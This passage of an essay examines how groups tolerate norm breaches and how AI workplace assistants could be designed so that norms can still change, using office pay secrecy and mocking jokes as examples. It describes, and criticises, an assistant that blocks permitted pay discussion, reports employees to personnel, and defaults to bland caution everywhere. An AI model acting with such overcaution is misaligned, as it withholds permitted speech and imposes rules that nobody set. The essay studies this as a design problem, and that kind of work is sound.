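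Suppose senior and junior employees each break the norm against discussing pay 50 times a year where a manager can hear them. The manager excuses 30 of the senior employees' breaches and 10 of the junior employees'. Penalizing every breach automatically would remove this unfairness, but the 40 breaches that the manager now excuses would be punished too. That may still be better for a junior employee who has lost a promotion over something her boss does freely, even if it slows change.

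Unequal tolerance also does less to change norms than one would expect from the total of 40. Junior staff who see only senior people get away with talking about pay may conclude that the rule still applies to everyone else. Strict enforcement against senior people might even help end the rule, much as members of Congress in Wizner's story acted because they were nervous about their own video rentals.

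However, equal treatment doesn't require automatic penalties for everyone. A rule that excused 20 breaches in each group would also be equal, and would leave as many unpunished as before. A uniform system can also be unfair if it monitors some people more closely than others. A program that scans the office chat will catch junior staff who work from home and compare bonuses there, but not executives who compare theirs over dinner.

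### Three rules for what to tolerate

A group could tolerate all deviance that doesn't harm others (the harm rule), tolerate only deviance that someone judges promising (the promise rule), or let people criticise a norm but not break it (the criticism rule). These rules lead to different decisions about the engineer who posts her own salary, and about a colleague who posts jokes mocking an immigrant's accent in the same chat.

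The harm rule is practical because people can often assess a breach's harm soon afterwards, whereas they may need decades to find out whether it led to a better norm. Harm also affects whether breaches are worth tolerating. Suppose one breach in 1,000 leads to a better norm. Tolerating such breaches is worthwhile only if the benefit of the better norm is more than 1,000 times the harm of the average breach. This condition is easy to meet if a breach does almost no harm and very hard to meet if it does serious harm.

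Under the harm rule, the engineer may post her salary. Some colleagues may feel embarrassed, and her manager may lose an advantage in the next pay negotiation. If these effects counted as harm, the rule would protect very little, since a breach can't change a norm without affecting other people. Mill did not think other people's displeasure alone was a good reason to restrain someone. But the rule would not protect the engineer if she posted everyone's salary from a stolen file, because she would be exposing people who had not agreed to it.

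The jokes are harder to judge because the man who posts them may sincerely believe they are harmless, as many slaveholders believed slavery did no harm. His immigrant colleague may know that she has stopped speaking in meetings because of them. So the harm rule works only if those who apply it listen to the people affected. A program that scores each joke separately could also miss harm that builds up over months.

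Much of the resistance that Anderson admires would also fail the harm rule. Enslaved people destroyed their owners' property, and boycotts cost businesses money. Mill's principle partly allows for this, because he wanted society to restrain acts that harm others "without justifiable cause". But someone must then decide which causes are justifiable, and the harm rule was supposed to avoid that judgement.

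The promise rule requires that judgement. It could protect the employee with the stolen file if the figures showed that women earned less for the same work, but it would not protect the jokes. Its weakness is that the judge often benefits from the norm. A firm that profits from pay secrecy is unlikely to find the engineer's message promising. Outside judges might be fairer, but they would still tend to overlook the promise in breaches that seem most absurd by current standards.

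Under the criticism rule, the engineer may write that pay secrecy is unfair but may not say what she earns. Her colleague may argue that the office is too sensitive about jokes but may not tell those jokes. The rule suits his case well because he can make his argument without using the immigrant as an example. But it doesn't guarantee that a good norm will survive. An election result was enough to weaken one in Pittsburgh, and widespread open criticism could do the same by making opposition look common.

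### Whether criticism is enough

The criticism rule works best when people misjudge one another's opinions. If most of the office privately rejects pay secrecy, a frank discussion could reveal this, and nobody would need to name a salary until most people were ready to. Polls similarly helped groups abandon the old norm in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues.

It works less well when people disagree about what life would be like under a different norm. Some of the engineer's colleagues may believe that open salaries would damage relations in the office, and argument is unlikely to settle this if none of them has worked with open salaries. Mill's case for experiments applies here, as does Anderson's point that the fugitives' escapes answered a claim that years of debate had not settled.

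The engineer's colleagues could learn about the effects of publishing salaries without anyone in the office breaking the norm first. They could look at a company that already publishes them, as people in Minnesota could look at Illinois, though they would learn less from a very different workplace. Their own firm could also publish salaries in one department for a year.

The criticism rule also assumes that someone with the power to change the norm will respond to criticism. An employer that gains from pay secrecy has little reason to respond. It could let the engineer argue for openness for years while nobody in the office learned what anyone else earned.

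## Designs that leave room for norms to change

Suppose an employer buys an assistant that reads every message in the company's chat tool. It learned what counts as unprofessional from the staff handbook and five years of messages. When an employee mentions a pay figure, the assistant flags her message as inappropriate and holds it back until she removes the figure. It also sends a copy to the personnel department, which keeps it indefinitely. It treats jokes about a colleague's accent the same way. The same rules apply in every office, and nobody has arranged to review them.

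The simplest fix is to delete the rule about pay. This is also the sensible fix in the United States, where employees have a legal right to discuss wages. But a developer that sells the assistant to thousands of firms can't know which of their other norms the staff would like to drop. A better design has to work even when nobody has checked whether people support a norm, and it still has to deal with the jokes.

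### Learning who supports a norm

Five years of messages will mostly show silence about pay, which could mean approval or fear. The firm could find out which with a private survey that, like the one suggested earlier for raters, compares people's own views with their guesses about others' views. A focus group would work less well, because people who hide their opinion in the office will probably hide it there too. Repeating the survey would let the assistant detect dissent and track whether it is growing or shrinking.

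A trend is easy to confuse with noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over sessions spanning up to two weeks. The 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others' answers varied more or less at random. Models trained on the least consistent people's answers predicted less accurately and got worse over time.

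Two weeks is a short time for anyone's morals to change, so probably much of this change was noise. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction, but the system can't tell which kind it is seeing from a bare choice between two patients. Group totals are safer to learn from than individual changes. If ten of 100 employees change their answer about pay at random, about as many will move one way as the other, and the total will hardly change.

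Old data should also count for less over time. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a program that infers norms by watching what software agents do. In the basic version, a single violation permanently removes an obligation from the program's list. An improved version keeps the norm if the ratio of compliance to violations is above a threshold.

Suppose the office assistant works like the improved version. Each month it sees 100 occasions on which someone could have mentioned pay, and it treats silence as a norm if people kept quiet more than four times as often as they mentioned it. For five years, people keep quiet 95 percent of the time. Then they start mentioning pay half the time. If the assistant counts every occasion it has seen, it will go on treating silence as a norm for 30 months. If it counts only the last three months, it will stop after one month.

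An assistant with a short memory is easier to fool, though. A few talkative people could produce the same result by posting 45 extra messages in a month, so the assistant should count people instead of messages. Forgetting is also risky for norms that people rarely have a chance to break. The assistant may go years without seeing anyone upload a stolen file of salaries, but that doesn't mean the staff have stopped minding. When the data behind a rule expires, the firm should ask the staff again before dropping the rule.

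### Adaptive alignment

Even with good data, an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values can hold her back, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. Their remedy, adaptive alignment, changes two settings when a user's values fall behind the social optimum, meaning the values that would serve her best in current conditions. The assistant influences her less, and it learns her new values faster. In slightly altered notation, Tomašev and colleagues write

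change in α = r(α₀ − α) − ηαd²

λ = λ₀ + hd²

where α is the assistant's influence, λ is its learning rate and d is the distance between the user's values and the optimum. The normal settings are α₀ and λ₀, while r, η and h determine how quickly the assistant responds. If d stays the same for long enough, α settles at α₀ × r/(r + ηd²). When r and η are equal, a distance of 1 halves the assistant's influence and a distance of 2 cuts it to a fifth. Both settings return to normal as the user catches up.

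Reducing the assistant's influence without also making it learn faster only postpones the problem. The employee's values lie on a scale from 0 (complete secrecy about pay) to 100 (complete openness). Her values and her assistant's record both stand at 20 when the optimum jumps to 80. The assistant stops influencing her, and after 45 steps her own experience has moved her to 74 (at the model's default rate). But if the assistant learns at a rate of only 0.01, its record has reached just 34. When its influence returns to 0.1, it pulls her back by 4 points in the next step, while experience moves her forward by 0.3. Tomašev and colleagues saw this kind of relapse in a simulation. If the assistant had learned at a rate of 0.5, its record would have reached 73 and it would hardly pull her back.

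Faster learning alone is not enough either if the assistant is very influential. With α at 0.8 and λ at 0.5, the employee needs about 120 steps to close nine tenths of the gap, compared with 45 without an assistant. Fast learning also has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments may cause oscillations, and an assistant that learns quickly will pick up the sort of noise that Keswani and colleagues measured.

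The main obstacle is that both formulas require d, and nobody can observe the optimum. In the simulations, the researchers choose it. In an office, someone would have to decide how openly the staff ought to talk about pay. If the employer decided, it could set the optimum at silence, and employees who wanted openness would count as having fallen behind.

An assistant can observe how far its record is from what the user now says and does. In the model, that gap settles at the speed of change divided by λ, so it shows how fast she is changing. A developer could reduce the assistant's influence whenever its predictions about her keep failing. This would make it easier for a user whose views were already changing to keep changing them, for better or worse. It wouldn't help an office where most people privately want to talk about pay but keep quiet, because their behaviour would match the record.

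### Informing people instead of rebuking them

When the engineer writes a message that includes her salary, the redesigned assistant points this out, tells her the message will reach 14 people, and asks whether she wants to send it. It doesn't call the message unprofessional. If she asks for more information, it tells her that 60 of the firm's 100 employees said in a private survey that they wouldn't mind such messages, and that the sales staff were less keen. It adds that managers reprimanded two of the 40 people who mentioned pay last year, and that the law protects her right to discuss pay.

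An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute includes a similar ability among the skills that AI agents need. It says an agent should distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an unintended breach, and tell the person it works for what good and bad social consequences to expect. The question about sending does part of this. It helps a colleague who has pasted his payslip into the wrong channel, and the engineer can answer yes.

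The best evidence for this design comes from the husbands in Riyadh, who changed their behaviour when they learned how many other men supported women's work, and from the laboratory groups that usually abandoned an outdated norm after a poll. A person or a computer program supplied the figures in those experiments, so an AI assistant might be less persuasive. Employees may also distrust a survey their employer ran.

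Accurate information won't always favour change. If most of the employees really mind talk about pay, the engineer may drop the idea. That seems fair, since she would be keeping quiet because of what her colleagues actually think. The Pittsburgh experiment is more worrying, because news of Trump's local victory made people more willing to support an anti-immigration group in public. An assistant that told the man with the jokes how many colleagues found them funny could do real damage. It should instead tell him how the jokes affect the people they are about.

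The assistant should also avoid guessing at the consequences of a breach. The language models that Rai and colleagues tested expected more gossip and confrontation than people did, so the assistant should instead report what happened after earlier breaches. It should give figures only for fairly large groups, because saying that one colleague objects in a team of five comes close to identifying that person.

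An assistant without such information is likely to fall back on caution. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that when designers don't know whether a user is in a library or a casino, they choose a bland default that suits the least forgiving setting. If some firms forbid talk about pay, a cautious developer may have its assistant discourage it at every firm.

### Doing less about minor breaches

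Researchers who study groups of software agents distinguish between regimentation, which makes it impossible to break a norm, and sanctioning, which only discourages breaches. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats sanctions essentially as fines. The original assistant used regimentation when it held back the engineer's message. The redesigned assistant lets the message through so her colleagues can see it. It still blocks a message when the harm would be serious and hard to undo, as when someone uploads the stolen salary file.

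A firm can also keep a rule while removing its penalty. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and Hubner (2024) extended a programming language for software agents so that norms and sanctions are separate items in the code. They wanted to encourage compliance while preserving the agents' autonomy. In the office, the same separation would let the firm keep the rule about pay in its handbook, with no penalty, while it found out whether anyone still wanted the rule.

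Doing nothing is a reasonable default for breaches that do little harm, and it is what Rai's raters usually expected of strangers. Software often has a different default. The prompts in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tell each simulated agent that it is responsible for reporting violations and that the agents it reports may be banned. A language model scores each suspected violation as 1 if it is clear, 0 if there is none and 0.5 if it is uncertain. An office system that worked this way should treat 0.5 as a reason to leave people alone, unless the possible harm is serious.

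Graduated sanctions start small and grow with each repeated breach. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many long-lived arrangements for sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation water. But she was explaining how groups keep useful rules, and graduated sanctions may be a bad way to leave room for new ones. They fall hardest on people who persist, and the deviators who changed the convention in Centola's groups succeeded by persisting. It would be better to increase the penalty with the harm done than with the number of breaches. The engineer could then mention her salary every month without facing a growing penalty, while the man with the jokes would face more than a warning if he drove a colleague out of meetings.

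The firm could also have the software check fewer messages. In the earlier example, software that detected all 100 breaches a year led to five times as many penalties as managers' observation. If it checked a random fifth of the messages, it would find about 20 breaches, and managers would penalise about 12, as they did without it. Random checks also don't depend on whom a manager likes or sits near, so they can let some breaches go undetected without favouring senior staff at the detection stage. However, they would miss four fifths of the jokes. For more harmful behaviour, the firm needs to act on every complaint from the people affected.

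Human discretion is useful only if the person using it is willing to be lenient. A manager who gains from pay secrecy may penalise every breach the software flags, and a busy one may approve the software's suggestions without reading them. A small panel of staff would have less reason to protect the secrecy rule. The panel should see the whole conversation, since a flagged sentence can look worse out of context.

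How long the firm keeps its records also matters. An employee who knows that the personnel department will still have her message in ten years has to consider how some future manager might react to it. If the firm deletes records of minor breaches after 30 days, she only has to worry about her current managers. But deletion can also make a slow campaign of petty insults look like a series of isolated incidents, so the colleague being insulted should be able to keep her own record and submit it with a complaint.

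### Letting communities set their own norms

The original assistant applied the same rules in every office. Under the quilt proposal, the company supplying the underlying AI model would keep some basic safeguards, and each community would shape the norms of its own systems within limits set by the wider society. The engineers and the sales staff could then have assistants with different rules about pay.

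Local norms allow part of a group to change before the rest, as one corner of the ten-person office did in the earlier model. The sales staff could also see whether open salaries caused resentment among the engineers before deciding for themselves.

People who dislike a local norm may be able to leave, which gives a community some reason to treat them well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes early democracies in which people who disliked a ruler's decisions could refuse to cooperate or move away.

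But many people can't leave. An employee's visa may depend on her job, and a teenager in a strict religious community may have no money and nowhere to go. Moving away doesn't always help either, as the honour killing in Milan shows. The people who describe a community's norms to a developer will often be its leaders, so local control could give them a better way to watch the members they already dominate.

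The law sets some limits. According to the Knight essay, religious groups in the United States may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. But shunning may be enough to control a teenager, so a developer could go further and build in protections that no community can remove. For example, the assistant could keep a teenager's questions private from her parents and community leaders, and tell her where to find outside help. A community might rightly object that these protections impose an outsider's values on it. Leibo and colleagues already accept some outer limits, so the disagreement is about how far those limits should protect individuals from their own group.

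Portable records would also make it harder to leave. The Knight essay suggests reputation networks that track how AI agents behave over time, so that others can avoid unreliable ones. A similar network for employees would let the engineer's next employer see that she had broken her last employer's rule about pay.

### Reviewing the rules

The redesigned assistant will still make mistakes, and some of its rules will go out of date. An employee who receives a penalty should therefore be able to appeal to people who can cancel the penalty and change the rule.

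The Knight essay proposes new bodies for this purpose, called Model Specification Institutions. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down what a community expects of AI agents and produce examples for training them. An agent unsure about a case could ask a jury, or a program that predicts how a jury would decide. The program would need regular checks against real juries, since it would otherwise keep applying old verdicts. Appeals also miss some cases, because an employee who never sends her message has nothing to appeal against.

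A rise in breaches is another possible reason to review a rule. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* outlines a system that continuously monitors software agents, compares their behaviour with the norms in force and decides which norms to revise. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) examines how a program could create or revise norms from records of behaviour. For example, if recorded collisions always happen when an agent is moving very fast, the program might introduce a speed limit. The paper proves that finding a minimal revision is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

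That is unlikely to be a problem for an office with 30 rules. A bigger problem is that the researchers take the system's goal as given. It is easy to agree that vehicles shouldn't collide, but staff and managers may disagree about what a rule on pay is for.

A rise in breaches is also hard to interpret. If the number of messages about pay doubles, the norm may be losing support, or the firm may have bought better detection software. If the number of jokes doubles, more people are probably getting hurt. The firm should check the private survey and complaints before it relaxes either rule. Because strict enforcement keeps breaches rare, the norms that most need a review may never trigger one.

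Expiry dates don't have this weakness. The rule about pay could lapse after two years unless most staff voted in a secret ballot to renew it. The rule against mocking people's accents should stay in force until someone makes a good case for removing it, since a majority that isn't affected might let it lapse out of indifference. Deciding which rules should expire requires a judgement about harm, and people will sometimes get it wrong.

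Some researchers hope that AI systems could learn how moral change happens and take it into account. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two sizes of language model on each century's texts, 18 models in all, to stand in for the people of the time. They measured the models' values on 19 dimensions and set three challenges for AI systems that learn from these models.

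In the first challenge, Follow, the AI system goes through the centuries in order and has to keep up with their changing values. The researchers consider this insufficient because a system that only follows people's values still tends to reinforce the status quo. The Predict challenge therefore rewards a system when its values resemble those of later centuries. In Coevolve, the system's answers are also used to train the simulated people, and the score depends on how closely those people's values then match those of later centuries.

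ProgressGym lets researchers compare methods on the same historical data, but its scoring assumes that later values are better. In Coevolve, if the simulated people's values matched those of only one century, matching the ninth century in the series would score nine times as high as matching the first. A century in which people became crueller would still count as progress. The texts are also almost entirely in English, and the researchers built their historical models from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern writing, so the medieval models may reflect some modern values.

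Each step in ProgressGym lasts a century, so it can't be used to predict whether an office is about to give up pay secrecy. Even a correct forecast would be a doubtful basis for the assistant's advice. If the assistant encouraged staff to talk about pay because its developer expected the norm to fall, it would be acting as a norm entrepreneur without having asked the staff what they wanted.

### Testing a design

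A useful test would measure how long a group takes to abandon a norm that most of its members reject, and how much harm the design allows in the meantime. Either measure alone is misleading, because an assistant that never intervened would score well on the first and one that blocked every doubtful message would score well on the second.

The ten-person office model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each employee breaks the pay norm in 5 percent of weeks and tells a hurtful joke in 2 percent, that the firm works 50 weeks a year, and that a rebuke from the assistant deters half of the breaches it applies to. As before, four people have to talk about pay in the same week for the norm to fall.

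| What the assistant rebukes | Hurtful jokes per year | Average wait for the pay norm to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 970 weeks |
| Jokes and all messages about pay | 5 | 13,800 weeks |
| Jokes only | 5 | 970 weeks |
| Jokes, and one in ten messages about pay by mistake | 5 | 1,180 weeks |

The assistant that rebukes only the jokes is clearly the best of the four, and an occasional mistake about pay does much less damage than a general rule against mentioning it. These figures follow from the assumptions, so they can't show whether real people would respond this way.

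To test how an AI assistant affects norm change, researchers could adapt the experiment with blue and green by Andreoni and colleagues. They could give some groups an assistant that rebuked anyone who tried the new colour, give others one that reported what the group privately preferred, and leave the rest without an assistant. Groups with a smaller penalty usually abandoned the old colour, so they could show whether rebukes delay change. The baseline groups never abandoned it, so rebukes could not have visibly slowed change there, but the baseline conditions would be better for testing whether information helps.

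Each group would also need a norm that protected someone, such as a rule against taking money from a shared fund. Researchers could then measure how much the other members lost under each assistant.

The test would be cheaper to run with simulated agents. The set-up in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, where agents can report one another and get them banned, could include a norm that most agents were told to dislike. But YS's warning about simulations with language models applies here, so such a test might be better at finding faults in the software than at estimating how long a human group would take to change the norm.

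*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) raises a more general problem with tests of this kind. It argues that precisely measuring how well an AI system serves people's values is impossible, because someone first has to write down what those values are. It adds that benchmarks influence what researchers count as progress. If developers competed to make groups drop norms quickly, they might build assistants that undermined good norms too.

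A laboratory partly avoids the problem because the researchers decide what each participant earns from each colour, so they know which outcome the participants should prefer. A firm can't know in this way which norms its employees should prefer. It could introduce the redesigned assistant in randomly chosen departments first, and privately survey employees in every department before and after about what they do and what they expect of one another. It would also have to record complaints about insults and leaks of private information. Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity in a group's opinions as an observable sign of lock-in, and the survey could track that as well. But diversity would also increase if more people began to think it acceptable to mock an accent, so a department with more varied opinions wouldn't necessarily be a better place to work.
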